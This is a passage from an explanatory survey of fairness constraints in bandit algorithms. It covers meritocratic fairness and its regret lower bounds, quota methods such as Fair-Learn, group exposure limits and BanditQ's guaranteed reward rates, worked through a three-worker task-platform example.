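A better fair algorithm couldn't avoid this, because Joseph and colleagues also proved that for every fair algorithm there is a problem on which it loses a constant amount per round for order K³ ln(1/δ) rounds. Their example uses success rates from about 1/3 to 2/3, spaced 1/(3K) apart. A coin toss decides whether arm i gets the i-th or the (i + 1)-th rate, so any two neighbouring arms tie with probability 1/4.

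A fair algorithm can't favour one neighbour over the other until it has all but ruled out a tie. To do that, it must work out which rung of the ladder at least one of them is on, and telling apart two rates that differ by 1/(3K) takes order K² pulls of that arm. Until then, neighbours must have equal chances of being pulled, and because the ladder links every arm to the next, all K arms must have equal chances. Each arm is then pulled once every K rounds on average, so order K² pulls take order K³ rounds. During those rounds the algorithm earns about 1/2 per round, while the best arm would earn at least 2/3.

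The cost depends on K in the same way in both bounds, which leaves little to tighten. *Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2024) still lists both bounds for this definition in a comparison table.

The rule would sacrifice less reward if it allowed a few violations. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017) studies payments that steer a short-sighted decision-maker towards choosing evenly among arms close to the best. Its scheme allows unfair rounds, but only of order K² ln(K/δ), which for large K is far fewer than the rounds of random choice that the strict rule can force. The settings differ, so the comparison is rough. Joseph and colleagues give a reason to resist such exceptions in their follow-up. If a small fraction of rounds may be unfair, it is unclear how to stop all the unfairness from falling on an equally small group of people.

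### When every applicant is different

So far each arm has had a single mean, but a lender sees an application before it decides. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm first receives information (the context) about its options, and the expected reward depends on it. In the 2016 version, each arm is a population, one applicant from each population arrives in every round, and the algorithm picks one of them. Each population has its own unknown function that turns an application into an expected reward, so a college, for instance, can give less weight to the SAT, an American admissions test, when applicants come from families that pay for tutors. The fairness rule compares the individuals who arrive in the same round.

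How much reward is lost to fairness in this setting depends on a model of learning called KWIK ("knows what it knows"). A KWIK learner receives examples one at a time. For each, it must either predict the value to within a small error ε or answer "I don't know", and it observes a (possibly noisy) value only if it answers "I don't know". With high probability, all its predictions must be accurate. The learner is judged by how many times it may have to answer "I don't know".

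Joseph and colleagues showed that a good KWIK learner can be turned into a good fair algorithm, and vice versa. To build the fair algorithm, they give each population its own KWIK learner. If every learner makes a prediction, the algorithm treats each prediction as the centre of a narrow confidence interval and applies chaining. If any learner outputs "I don't know", the algorithm picks an applicant at random.

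More surprisingly, a fair algorithm with low regret can also be used to learn an unknown expected reward. The learner simulates the algorithm on two arms. The first arm's expected reward is the unknown value, and the second's is a number that the learner raises in small steps from 0 to 1. Because the algorithm is fair, it can prefer the first arm only when the unknown value is higher than that number, and the second only when the value is lower, so the value lies where its preference flips. If the algorithm is indifferent at two different settings, the learner answers "I don't know". The arms differ in at least one of those settings, so indifference there loses reward, and an algorithm with low regret can't be indifferent often.

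This means that fairness adds little regret when a learner can tell what it doesn't know, and a great deal when it can't. Linear rewards, in which each feature of an application adds a fixed amount, are manageable, but rewards that depend on a list of requirements are hard. Suppose borrowers repay only if they meet some unknown subset of d yes-or-no conditions, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. An ordinary algorithm can start by treating every condition as necessary and drop a condition whenever someone who fails it repays. Its regret is at most of order K²d, but while learning it ranks some good borrowers below others who are no better.

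A fair algorithm can't take this shortcut. With 30 conditions there are more than a billion possible applications, and in the worst case a KWIK learner has to answer "I don't know" to all but one of them. Joseph and colleagues concluded that a fair algorithm may make no useful progress for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with d.

### What the linear follow-up changed

The follow-up focuses on linear rewards and no longer divides applicants into populations. The same linear function of d features gives every applicant's expected reward. Up to K applicants may arrive in a round, and the algorithm may accept one of them, a fixed number or everyone who qualifies. It doesn't require data on group membership, and its guarantee covers every pair of individuals.

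For picking one applicant per round, the regret is of order dK√T, up to logarithms. The earlier bound for linear rewards was of order T^(4/5)·K^(6/5)·d^(3/5). For a direct comparison, the new bound must account for the populations in the earlier setting, which raises it to dK²√T, but it is still better. With ten features and five populations, the old guarantee becomes useful after about 15.6 million rounds and the new one after about 62,500, ignoring constants and logarithms.

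The follow-up also considered infinitely many options, such as every point in a square. With linear rewards, the best option is always at a corner, so the algorithm compares the two corners that look best and picks the better one once it has enough data to distinguish them. Until then it chooses at random from the whole set. Its regret is of order ln T divided by the square of the gap between the best corner and the second best. Some dependence on this gap is unavoidable, since any fair algorithm can have regret of order one over the gap on a square.

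When the arms form a circle, a fair algorithm can't learn. A circle has no corners, and every point has neighbours that the data can't separate from it. These neighbours form a chain around the whole circle, so a fair algorithm has to choose at random forever and its regret grows in proportion to T. Algorithms without the fairness rule do learn on a circle.

### The 2026 result for contextual bandits

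These results cover only the applicants who turn up. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, study platforms with a fixed set of arms, such as video creators, and a stream of viewers whose profiles are the contexts. Their stricter standard, uniform fairness, requires the rule to hold in every round for every possible viewer, including kinds of viewer who rarely or never appear, with a failure probability of about 1/T.

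For linear rewards, the fairness requirement raises the lowest achievable worst-case regret from order log T to order log² T, and their algorithm achieves the log² T rate. At a million rounds, the extra factor of log T is about 14, before constants.

Their proof uses two arms. Each viewer has a number x, drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The first arm's mean reward for that viewer is x, and the second arm's is an unknown constant θ, the same for every viewer. After t rounds, the platform knows θ only to within about √(log T / t) at the level of certainty the rule demands. It has to toss a coin for any viewer whose x is closer to θ than that.

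The chance that a viewer falls into this zone and the average loss when one does are both proportional to the zone's width, so the expected loss in round t is about (log T)/t. Summing 1/t over all the rounds gives the second factor of log T. An ordinary algorithm acts on its best guess, which is off by about 1/√t, so it loses only about 1/t in round t.

This is far below the √T of the follow-up because the assumptions make the problem easier. Viewers arrive at random from a fixed distribution, near-ties are rare, and each arm is clearly the best choice for some share of viewers. Ben is a little worse than Ana for everybody, so the theorem doesn't cover his case. The theorem also treats the number of arms as fixed, so it doesn't contradict the K³ bound.

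In simulations with ten arms and 5,000 rounds, the fair algorithm made far fewer unfair decisions than standard algorithms, and its regret was on the same scale as theirs. A test on data about 6,497 real wines gave similar results, though Zhang and Wang invented the profits of the three agents who competed to sell the wines.

Sellers can inflate ratings and clicks, which a fair algorithm uses to decide which arm to prefer. Zhang and Wang proved that a small amount of manipulation, totalling at most a power of log T, can make their own fair algorithm favour one of two equally good arms in a constant fraction of all rounds. Because the arms are equally good, the platform loses hardly any reward, and an operator who monitors only regret would not notice the unfairness.

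The remedy explores for longer and requires larger differences before it favours any arm. This adds regret in proportion to the total manipulation, and in the worst case no algorithm that stays fair under such manipulation can avoid that extra regret. The operator must also know in advance an upper limit on the total manipulation.

### Objections and the reply

The obvious complaint is that FairBandits gives Ben as much work as Ana for 295,000 tasks and then none, because of a difference of two percentage points. UCB1 still gives him a task now and then. The rule limits which arm can have the higher chance of being chosen, but not how much higher that chance can be. Once the platform is sure that Ana is better, the rule allows both a 51 to 49 split and a 100 to 0 split, and a no-regret algorithm will move towards the second.

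Ana can also complain about the rule, although it is meant to protect her. Over the first 10,000 tasks she gets 44 per cent of the work under FairBandits, compared with 63 per cent under UCB1, while Cleo gets over four times as much as she would under UCB1. A defender of the rule can reply that a lottery never ranks Ana below a worse rival, and that she has no claim to preference before anyone has evidence that she is better. Whether this satisfies her depends on whether she objects to losing tasks at all or only to the reason she loses them.

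The rule also treats rewards as a true measure of merit. If some clients reject Cleo's work out of prejudice, her mean reward will be lower, and the rule will then allow the platform to favour everyone else over her. The follow-up explicitly assumes an accurate link between features and true quality, and does not claim to correct biased data or past injustice.

Its general reply is that the rule is a minimum. Joseph and colleagues call it "weakly meritocratic" because it forbids favouring a worse option but doesn't require favouring a better one. An algorithm that always chooses at random complies. A platform that wants to do more for Ben can add another rule, and the lower bounds apply to any stricter standard that includes this one.

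That reply answers critics who would give every worker the same minimum share, since equal minimums never put a worse worker ahead of a better one. But it fails against Sinha's minimum rate of reward, which can. To guarantee each of the three workers 0.2 accepted tasks per round, the platform must give Cleo a third of the tasks, while Ben needs only about 26 per cent. If Ana gets the rest, Cleo receives more work than Ben because she is worse at it, which the meritocratic rule forbids.

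## Guarantee every arm a share of the pulls

FairBandits sends Ben nothing after about task 295,000. A platform that wants to keep him can guarantee him a fraction of the work, say one task in five, whatever his acceptance rate. This kind of rule gives every arm a quota, written r, which is the minimum share of the rounds it must get. The algorithm tries to maximise reward in the remaining rounds.

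The reason for a quota depends on what the arms represent. Li, Liu and Ji argue in *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints* (2019) that workers who can count on some tasks are more satisfied and more likely to stay. Some advertisers pay a fixed fee for a period, and the website owes them a minimum number of displays however few visitors click. In a wireless network, each device needs a minimum fraction of its packets to arrive. Patil and colleagues add that a quota stops one advertiser from monopolising a search page. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would accept if they didn't know their own talents or luck. On this view, people who might turn out to be Cleo would agree on a guaranteed minimum.

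### Keeping the promise in every round

Patil and colleagues' algorithm, Fair-Learn, wraps around any ordinary bandit algorithm. Before each round t, it calculates each arm's shortfall, r·(t − 1) − N, where N is the number of times the arm has been pulled. The operator sets a tolerance α, the number of pulls by which an arm may fall behind. If any shortfall exceeds α, Fair-Learn pulls the arm with the largest shortfall. Otherwise, the ordinary algorithm chooses the arm.

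Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a quota of 20 per cent and the tolerance is zero. To see what the quota does by itself, suppose also that the ordinary algorithm always picks Ana, and that ties between shortfalls go to whoever comes first in the alphabet. The first ten tasks go as follows:

| Task | Ana's shortfall | Ben's shortfall | Cleo's shortfall | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ana |
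| 2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Ben, by quota |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 | Cleo, by quota |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | Ana |
| 5 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Ana |
| 6 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | Ana |
| 7 | −2.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Ben, by quota |
| 8 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 | Cleo, by quota |
| 9 | −2.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | Ana |
| 10 | −3.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Ana |

Ana ends with six tasks and Ben and Cleo with two each, which exactly meets their quotas. With a tolerance of 1, Ben and Cleo would have waited until tasks 7 and 8 for their first tasks, and Ana would have ended with eight.

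Patil and colleagues proved that after every round t, each arm has been pulled at least ⌊r·t⌋ − α times, where ⌊r·t⌋ is r·t rounded down to a whole number. This holds in every run, whichever ordinary bandit algorithm is used inside theirs, and the operator needn't know how many rounds there will be. The quotas must add up to less than 1, and with K arms each quota must be below 1/(K − 1).

The second condition is needed because several arms can fall behind at once, and Fair-Learn can pull only one per round. Since the quotas add up to less than 1, the shortfalls add up to less than zero, so at least one arm is always ahead of its quota and at most K − 1 are behind. In the worst case, all K − 1 exceed the tolerance in the same round. Fair-Learn then pulls them one at a time, and each round the shortfall of every arm still waiting grows by less than 1/(K − 1) of a pull. By the time the last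 arm is pulled, its shortfall exceeds the tolerance by less than one pull.

The 2020 version of the paper capped quotas at 1/K, and the 2021 journal version raised the cap to 1/(K − 1). The guarantee can fail for larger quotas. In a simulation with twelve arms, three of them with quotas of 30 per cent, an arm fell one pull further behind than the rule allows. Patil and colleagues conjecture that no arm ever falls further behind than that.

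### What a guaranteed share costs

The best policy that obeys the quotas gives each inferior arm its quota, less the tolerance, and the best arm everything else. Fair-benchmark regret therefore counts only the pulls beyond that. Leaving out rounding, and assuming the quotas exceed the tolerance:

R_fair(T) = sum over the arms of Δ · (E[N(T)] − (r·T − α))

Best-arm regret is the sum of Δ · E[N(T)], so rearranging gives the cost of the quota:

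R(T) = T · (sum of r·Δ) − α · (sum of Δ) + R_fair(T)

The first term grows each round by the sum of each guaranteed share times its gap. For quotas of 20 per cent, that is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.044 accepted tasks lost per task, or 5.5 per cent of what Ana alone would deliver. Cleo's quota accounts for 0.040 of this and Ben's for 0.004, or half of one per cent of Ana's output. With α = 100, the tolerance reduces the total loss by 22 accepted tasks, however long the platform runs.

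The last term is the reward lost while learning, and it is small. Patil and colleagues proved that when the fair algorithm uses UCB1, its fair-benchmark regret stays below (1 + π²/3) times the sum of the gaps for large enough T. Here that bound is 0.94, less than one accepted task over the whole run. This doesn't contradict Lai and Robbins, because the quota already provides the minimum pulls they showed are necessary, and the benchmark has to make those pulls too.

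The bound applies to an arm once its quota exceeds 8 ln T / Δ² pulls. This happens after about 9,100 tasks for Cleo and 1.4 million for Ben. Until then the regret can grow logarithmically, and in the worst case it is of order √(T ln T), as for UCB1 without quotas. If every arm has a quota, even the follow-the-leader rule eventually works, because an unlucky first task can no longer exclude Ana permanently.

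The next table estimates the shares with and without quotas, assuming as before that averages equal the true means.

| | UCB1, 10,000 tasks | With 20% quotas | UCB1, 1,000,000 tasks | With 20% quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 63% | 51% | 96% | 60% |
| Ben | 34% | 29% | 4.3% | 20% |
| Cleo | 2.9% | 20% | 0.07% | 20% |
| Accepted tasks lost | 125 | 458 | 1,000 | 44,000 |

Ben is worse off with the quotas over the first 10,000 tasks, because UCB1 was already giving him more than a fifth of the work and Cleo's quota comes partly out of his share. His own quota starts to matter only after about 48,000 tasks, since a quota has no effect while the algorithm would give the arm more than that share anyway.

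An operator who knows T in advance can give each arm its r·T pulls at the start and run UCB1 afterwards. Patil and colleagues describe this version, and its regret against the fair benchmark is at most logarithmic. But a worker who receives her whole quota at the start may get nothing for the rest of the run.

Even Fair-Learn can leave an arm unpulled for a long time, because it counts pulls from the first round and an arm pulled often early on can stay above its quota. In one simulation with quotas of 1 per cent, the second-best of five arms got nine pulls between rounds 5,000 and 15,000, whereas a steady 1 per cent would have given it a hundred. This is a serious defect when the arm is a worker who needs the income to pay rent. Patil and colleagues left it as an open problem.

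### When arms are sometimes unavailable

Fair-Learn assumes that Ben can always take a task. Li and colleagues allow for "sleeping" arms, such as a worker who is offline or an advertisement that is irrelevant to the current visitor, and let the algorithm pull several arms at once. Each arm has a running debt. The debt rises by r every round, falls by one whenever the algorithm pulls the arm, and never drops below zero. In each round the algorithm pulls the available arms with the highest values of

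debt + η · (weight of the arm) · (UCB index, capped at 1)

The operator chooses η. If we ignore the margins of error and set all weights to 1, then with η = 100 Cleo's debt must exceed Ana's by 20 tasks (100 × 0.20) before Cleo gets a task ahead of Ana. With η = 1,000, the gap must be 200 tasks. A higher η therefore earns more reward early on but makes Cleo wait longer.

Because debts can't go negative, an arm that gets more than its share early on doesn't have to wait until the surplus is used up, as it does under Fair-Learn. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it covers only average shares in the long run, not any particular round. The bound on regret per round has two parts. One shrinks like √(ln T / T), and the other, the number of arms divided by 2η, shrinks only if the operator raises η.

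Li and colleagues tested this with three arms, two pulled per round, and quotas of 50, 60 and 40 per cent. An algorithm without quotas gave the weakest arm 40 per cent of the rounds instead of 50. Their algorithm met every quota by round 20,000, but with η = 1,000 the weakest arm was still short for roughly the first half of the run. Patil and colleagues later ran both methods on three arms. With the debt method, arms fell well behind their quotas in the first 200 rounds, while Fair-Learn kept every quota. Over a million rounds on another problem, the two methods had comparable fair-benchmark regret.

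The debt method has proved easy to adapt. *Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Sleeping Arms and Long-Term Fairness Constraints* (2020) replaces the UCB index with a Thompson draw. *On the Regularity and Fairness of Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit* (Wu and Li, 2025) adds a term for the time since an arm last earned a reward, to address the long gaps directly, but it guarantees reward instead of pulls. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues, 2025) also guarantees reward. *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Xiong and Li, 2023) keeps the minimum on pulls for arms whose condition keeps changing, and proves that with high probability both the lost reward and the violations of the minimum grow more slowly than T.

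### Limits for groups of content

A news site has thousands of articles, so a quota for each would make little sense. In *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018) instead set limits for groups of arms. In every round, for every type of user, the probability of showing something from a group must lie between a lower and an upper limit. Suppose every article leans either Republican or Democratic, and neither group may make up more than 75 per cent of the articles shown. Then at least a quarter of the articles a Republican reader sees lean Democratic, and the site can choose which ones.

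Their faster algorithm first finds the probabilities within the limits that have the highest expected reward under its current estimates. It usually draws an article from those, and occasionally from a fixed distribution that also respects the limits and gives every article a chance. Its fair-benchmark regret grows like log T, with a multiplier that gets large when the best and second-best corner points of the set of allowed probabilities earn almost the same reward.

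The more readers dislike what they wouldn't have chosen, the more the limits reduce reward. On artificial data, complying with the "80 per cent rule", an American legal test that compares how often different groups are selected, reduced revenue by less than 5 per cent. On ratings from 21 real news readers, Celis and colleagues assumed that articles from a category a reader never opened would earn nothing. With tight limits, their algorithms did little better on these ratings than choosing at random within the limits.

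A minimum share can also depend on demand. *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks* (2023) studies a rule that every user must see at least a little of any category of content that some users see. Under this rule, the algorithm need not show anyone content that nobody wants. The paper proves a regret bound of order n√(kT), up to logarithmic factors, for n users and k categories, and a nearly matching lower bound for one version of the rule.

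### Changing rewards and different kinds of task

Fair-Learn's guarantee on pulls holds for any rewards, but its regret bounds assume that each arm's mean reward is fixed. *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. Its algorithm updates its probabilities much as EXP3 does, but uses only probabilities that give every arm at least a set chance v in each round, averaged over the kinds of task that may arrive. Over T rounds, with M kinds of task and K arms, its regret against the best fixed probabilities that obey the same rule is of order √(TMK ln K), which is essentially the rate without any minimum.

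In the earlier example where arm B failed throughout the first half of a run and succeeded throughout the second, Hedge gave B about 59 of 10,000 pulls. A minimum chance of 20 per cent would give B at least 2,000 on average. Chen and colleagues also tried rewards that swapped between two arms each time the algorithm succeeded. In that test, raising the minimum improved the results of a UCB algorithm with quotas, because the algorithm relied less on estimates that kept going out of date.

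A minimum share may not reduce the total reward if the arm is best at some kinds of task. If Ben is the best translator and a third of the tasks are translations, a 20 per cent quota never forces the platform to use him where he is weaker. In a simulation where one arm was best only in a situation that arose 10 per cent of the time, performance began to fall once the minimum passed 10 per cent. If an arm is worse at everything, less reward is lost when it gets its quota on the tasks where it is closest to the best arm. In another simulation, the gap was 0.6 for one kind of task and 0.2 for the other, so using the weaker arm only for the second kind halves the loss compared with spreading its pulls evenly.

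Chen and colleagues checked this with an online quiz that paired 37 people from the United States with 37 from India. The algorithm assigned questions about the two countries and guaranteed each partner at least a third of them. Pairs answered 56 per cent correctly when the algorithm took the subject into account and 49 per cent when it didn't, and players rated the first version no less fair. Both versions had the minimum, so the quiz measured the benefit of using the subject but not the minimum's effect on performance or trust. Claure and colleagues had studied those effects earlier with a Tetris game.

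### Finding the best arm under a quota

Sometimes the aim is to identify the best arm in as few pulls as possible. Russo and Vannella's *Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* adds minimum selection rates to this problem. Its algorithm, F-TaS, repeatedly estimates each arm's mean reward, computes the split of pulls that would identify the best arm fastest while respecting the minimums, and draws the next arm from that split. It stops when a statistical test reaches the required confidence. As that confidence rises, the number of pulls comes within a constant factor of the fewest possible.

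On the task platform, the hard part is telling whether Ana is better than Ben. The split that finds the best worker fastest gives each of them almost half the tasks and Cleo about one in 400. A 20 per cent minimum for each worker gives Cleo a fifth of the tasks. Those tasks provide almost no useful information, so the search takes about a quarter longer.

In general, the number of pulls rises by at most a constant times the smaller of 1/(1 − the sum of the minimums) and 1/(K × the smallest minimum). The increase depends on which arms the minimums favour. In a simulation with ten arms and 90 per cent confidence, F-TaS needed about 259 pulls when the minimums roughly matched the fastest split, the same as an algorithm without minimums. It needed 935 when the minimums favoured the least informative arms.

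### Who sets the quota, and on what grounds

The main objection to quotas is that they ignore merit. Cleo gets the same guarantee as Ben, although his work fails only slightly more often than Ana's and hers fails twice as often. Because of Cleo's quota, clients accept 40 fewer tasks in every thousand. Quotas can also conflict with Joseph and colleagues' rule. Under Fair-Learn, Cleo was certain to get task 3 without any evidence that she was better than Ana. Filling equal quotas by lottery avoids this conflict but makes the amount of work uncertain. Over a hundred tasks, a worker with a 20 per cent chance of getting each one gets about 20, give or take 4.

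Defenders of quotas accept that quotas ignore merit, because they see a quota as an entitlement. Patil and colleagues describe it as a minimum that each person may claim, with the remaining pulls still allocated by merit. They also hold that guaranteeing any arm more than an equal share, 1/K, would be unfair.

Each of the three workers' quotas can therefore be anything from zero to a third, and the algorithm takes the number as given. The formula for lost reward can help with the choice. Quotas of 10 per cent would lose 2.75 per cent of the achievable reward, and quotas close to a third about 9 per cent, although the platform learns the gaps only as it goes along. An advertiser's contract or a network's service standard may supply the number, but workers often have no such document. Rawls's thought experiment supports having some minimum but doesn't determine its size, and the people in it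 might also turn out to be clients.

Celis and colleagues deliberately left the limits open because the right notion of fairness depends on the application. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2019) let the people affected choose, by building a demonstration news feed with a dashboard where readers can see the political leaning of what they read and set the limits. This suits readers because their choices mostly affect their own feeds, but if Ben could set his own quota, Ana and the clients would be worse off.

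A quota also doesn't control which rounds an arm gets. A platform could give Ben his full 20 per cent and fill it with clients who reject nearly everything. Zhang and Wang point out that minimum exposure can hide treatment at odds with merit if it is concentrated in rare situations, and *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that such rules protect arms without ensuring that similar individuals get similar treatment.

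## Guarantee every arm a rate of reward

A guaranteed share of the tasks doesn't guarantee an income, because a worker earns nothing when the client rejects the work. Sinha argues that workers care about what they earn, not how often the platform calls on them, and therefore guarantees reward. Every protected arm must yield at least a target reward of λ per round, averaged over all rounds, and the algorithm pulls it as often as that takes. Baudry, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Guaranteed Revenue per Arm*, make a similar case for people who post content online, whose income depends on plays or advertising, neither of which is determined by how often a site recommends them.

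The table compares a 20 per cent quota with a target of 0.2 accepted tasks per round. It assumes that the platform knows the true acceptance rates and gives all spare tasks to Ana.

| Per 100 tasks | Tasks under the quota | Accepted | Tasks under the target | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 48 | 41 | 33 |
| Ben | 20 | 15.6 | 26 | 20 |
| Cleo | 20 | 12 | 33 | 20 |

The two guarantees also respond differently when a worker's acceptance rate changes. If clients began to accept 70 per cent of Cleo's work instead of 60, the quota would raise her earnings from 12 to 14. Under the target, the platform would cut her tasks from 33 to 29 and she would still earn 20, so she would do less work for the same money but couldn't earn more by improving. If clients reject her work out of prejudice, the target makes up for the loss by giving her more tasks, which the quota doesn't do.

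### Which targets are possible

An arm with mean reward μ needs a share λ/μ of the rounds to earn λ per round. All the targets together are therefore feasible only if

λ₁/μ₁ + λ₂/μ₂ + … ≤ 1

Arms with low mean rewards need many rounds to meet their targets. An arm with a mean of 0.1 and a target of 0.05 needs half of all rounds. The three workers' targets of 0.2 take 84 per cent of rounds, and the highest equal target they could all meet is about 0.238. Adding a fourth worker with a target of 0.05, whose clients accept only one task in ten, would make it impossible to meet all four targets.

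The platform doesn't know the means when it sets the targets. Sinha suggests estimating them from past data and leaving a margin. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the targets are safe, to a first approximation, when

(sum of λ/μ̂) + ε · (sum of λ/μ̂²) ≤ 1

where μ̂ is the estimated mean. With estimates of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.60, this allows an ε of up to 0.13. The exact limit is nearer 0.11, because the approximation is too generous when errors are large.

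Such estimates are good enough to set targets but not to fix the shares of tasks in advance, so the algorithm has to keep correcting the shares as results come in. If the platform believed that clients accept 55 per cent of Cleo's work, it would give her 36.4 per cent of the tasks instead of 33.3, and lose about 6,000 more accepted tasks in every million. If it believed the figure was 65 per cent, she would earn 0.185 per round instead of 0.2 for as long as the platform ran.

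If the targets are infeasible, someone must decide which workers get less than their target. Baudry and colleagues describe several options. With a target of 0.3 for each worker, the platform could scale every target down by the same factor, which gives each worker 0.238. Or it could serve the workers with the highest means first, which gives Ana and Ben their full 0.3 and leaves Cleo with 0.144. The second option has the smaller total shortfall, but Cleo bears all of it.

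### How BanditQ works

BanditQ, Sinha's algorithm, never calculates the shares λ/μ. It keeps a queue for each protected arm, which is a running total of how far the arm's earnings have fallen behind, and a longer queue makes that arm's successes count for more. With bandit feedback, each round goes as follows:

1. A learning algorithm (the learner) chooses an arm at random, using probabilities based on past rounds.
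2. The chosen arm gives a reward r.
3. BanditQ passes the learner a surrogate reward of (Q + V) · r in place of r. Here Q is the arm's queue before the round and V is a constant that the operator chooses.
4. Every protected arm's queue grows by its target λ, and the chosen arm's queue shrinks by r. No queue can fall below zero, and the queues of unprotected arms stay at zero.

Suppose Cleo's target is 0.2 and the first five tasks go to other workers, so her queue reaches 1.0. If she gets the sixth task and the client accepts her work, her queue falls to 0.2. If the client rejects it, her queue rises to 1.2, and the learner will give her next success slightly more weight. Under a quota, the task would count toward her share in both cases.

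The constant V sets how long a protected arm waits. Sinha recommends √T, which is 100 for 10,000 tasks. While all the queues are empty, Ana's tasks have an average surrogate reward of 80 and Cleo's 60, so the learner tends to choose Ana. Cleo's queue grows until it reaches about 33, when her average surrogate reward is also 80 (0.60 × 133). If it grows further, the learner starts to favour her and her queue shrinks. Ben's queue balances at only 2.6, because his work is nearly as good as Ana's.

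If the learner held the queues exactly at those levels, Cleo would finish 33 accepted tasks short of her 2,000. A real learner reacts late and makes mistakes, so its queues can be longer.

### Why the learner has to be adversarial

The workers' success rates are fixed, but the learner's surrogate rewards change with the queues. One of Cleo's successes counts for 100 when her queue is empty and 133 when it is 33. UCB, which is designed for stochastic rewards, would average the two, although only the current queue matters for the next decision. The surrogate rewards also depend on the learner's earlier choices, since every task it gives to Ana lengthens Cleo's queue. An algorithm for adversarial rewards is a better fit because it doesn't need rewards to come from a fixed distribution.

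It must also cope with rewards of unknown size, because nobody knows beforehand how long the queues will get. The usual form of EXP3 assumes that the range of rewards is known. For bandit feedback, Sinha uses Putta and Agrawal's 2022 algorithm, whose regret scales with the rewards that actually occur. For full information, he uses online gradient ascent, which shifts the probabilities a little in each round towards the arms with higher surrogate rewards.

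Putta and Agrawal's theorem assumes that the adversary fixes all the rewards before the first round, but the queues are not fixed in advance. Sinha replies that the queues in any round depend only on earlier rounds. The learner is therefore in the same position as if an opponent had chosen the rewards at the end of the previous round, and the bound still holds.

This design creates the need for an adversarial learner. Baudry and colleagues estimate the arms' real means directly, and UCB works well in their algorithms.

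### Why the queues stay short

Sinha's proof follows S(t), the expected sum of the squared queue lengths after t rounds, and shows that

S(t) + 2V · (regret so far) ≤ 2t + 2 · (the learner's regret on the surrogate rewards)

Regret here is fair-benchmark regret, measured against the best fixed set of probabilities that meets every target on average. The inequality relies on feasibility, meaning that some fixed set of probabilities would keep every queue from growing on average. The learner earns nearly as much surrogate reward as that set would. Successes by arms with long queues earn the most surrogate reward, so the learner can't neglect those arms for long without falling behind that set.

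The learner's regret grows only like the square root of the sum of past values of S, plus a term of order V√t. If a queue grew in proportion to t, the left side of the inequality would grow like t² but the square root on the right only like t^(3/2), which is impossible for large t. Very negative regret could also leave room for a large S(t), but no round's reward exceeds 1, so regret can't fall below −t, and the queues can't exceed order √(VT).

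A queue is always at least as long as the arm's shortfall against its target, so this bound also limits the shortfall. Substituting the bound into the inequality limits the regret to order T/√V, or √(KT) if that is larger. A higher V means less regret and longer queues. Setting V = √T makes both of order T^(3/4).

| Setting | Regret | Shortfall of a protected arm |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) |
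| Full information, with the extra condition below | √(KT) | T^(3/4) |
| Bandit feedback | K^(3/4) · T^(3/4) | K^(1/4) · T^(3/4) |
| Full information, V = 0 | no guarantee | √T |
| Bandit feedback, V = 0 | no guarantee | K^(3/8) · T^(5/8) |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The extra condition is that S(t) never decreases. Sinha calls this mild and notes that some related queueing models have a similar property, but he doesn't prove it for BanditQ. Without the condition, the √(KT) rate still holds for the average of the regrets after each round from 1 to T, but the regret after any one round could be larger. If no arm has a target, BanditQ's regret is of order √T under both kinds of feedback.

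T^(3/4) shrinks slowly as a fraction of T, from 10 per cent at 10,000 rounds to about 3 per cent at a million. Cleo's target for 10,000 tasks is 2,000 accepted ones, so a shortfall of 1,000 would be half her promised income. Under bandit feedback, the regret bound gives the operator no useful guarantee until T exceeds about K³, which is a billion rounds for a thousand arms.

The guarantee covers any long stretch of the run, including the middle. An arm's queue equals the most it has fallen behind its target over any stretch ending now, so a short queue means the arm hasn't fallen far behind over any of them. Over any stretch much longer than T^(3/4) rounds, a protected arm's average earnings come close to its target or exceed it. Fair-Learn, the quota algorithm of Patil and colleagues, gives no such guarantee. But in a run of a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 rounds, which may be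 a long wait for a worker who needs rent money.

### The simulation, and why its regret is negative

Sinha simulated five arms with mean rewards of 0.335, 0.203, 0.241, 0.781 and 0.617 for two million rounds. The first two arms had targets of 0.167 and 0.067 reward per round, which take about half and a third of the rounds respectively to meet. That leaves about a sixth of the rounds for the best arm, the fourth, so even the fair benchmark earns less than half of what always pulling that arm would.

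The earnings of both protected arms converged to their targets, with full information and with bandit feedback. Regret was negative for most of the run and ended at roughly −15,000 with full information and below −20,000 with bandit feedback, so BanditQ earned more than the best fixed policy that obeys the targets.

Sinha explains that the benchmark must use probabilities that meet the targets in every round, while BanditQ may fall behind and catch up later. The balance calculation used for Cleo can estimate how much reward BanditQ gains from this. With V at 1,414, the first arm's queue should settle near 1,900 and the second's near 4,000. These are the amounts by which the arms' rewards are still short of their targets at the end of the run. Making up the shortfalls would take about 5,600 pulls of the first arm and 20,000 of the second, but BanditQ has used those pulls on the best arm instead.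 The gain is about 14,000, close to the regret in the full-information run.

So the negative regret arises largely because the protected arms get less reward than they were guaranteed. The shortfall is small, since the second arm gets about 0.065 per round instead of 0.067, or 3 per cent less. But negative regret doesn't show that the guarantee came without a loss of reward.

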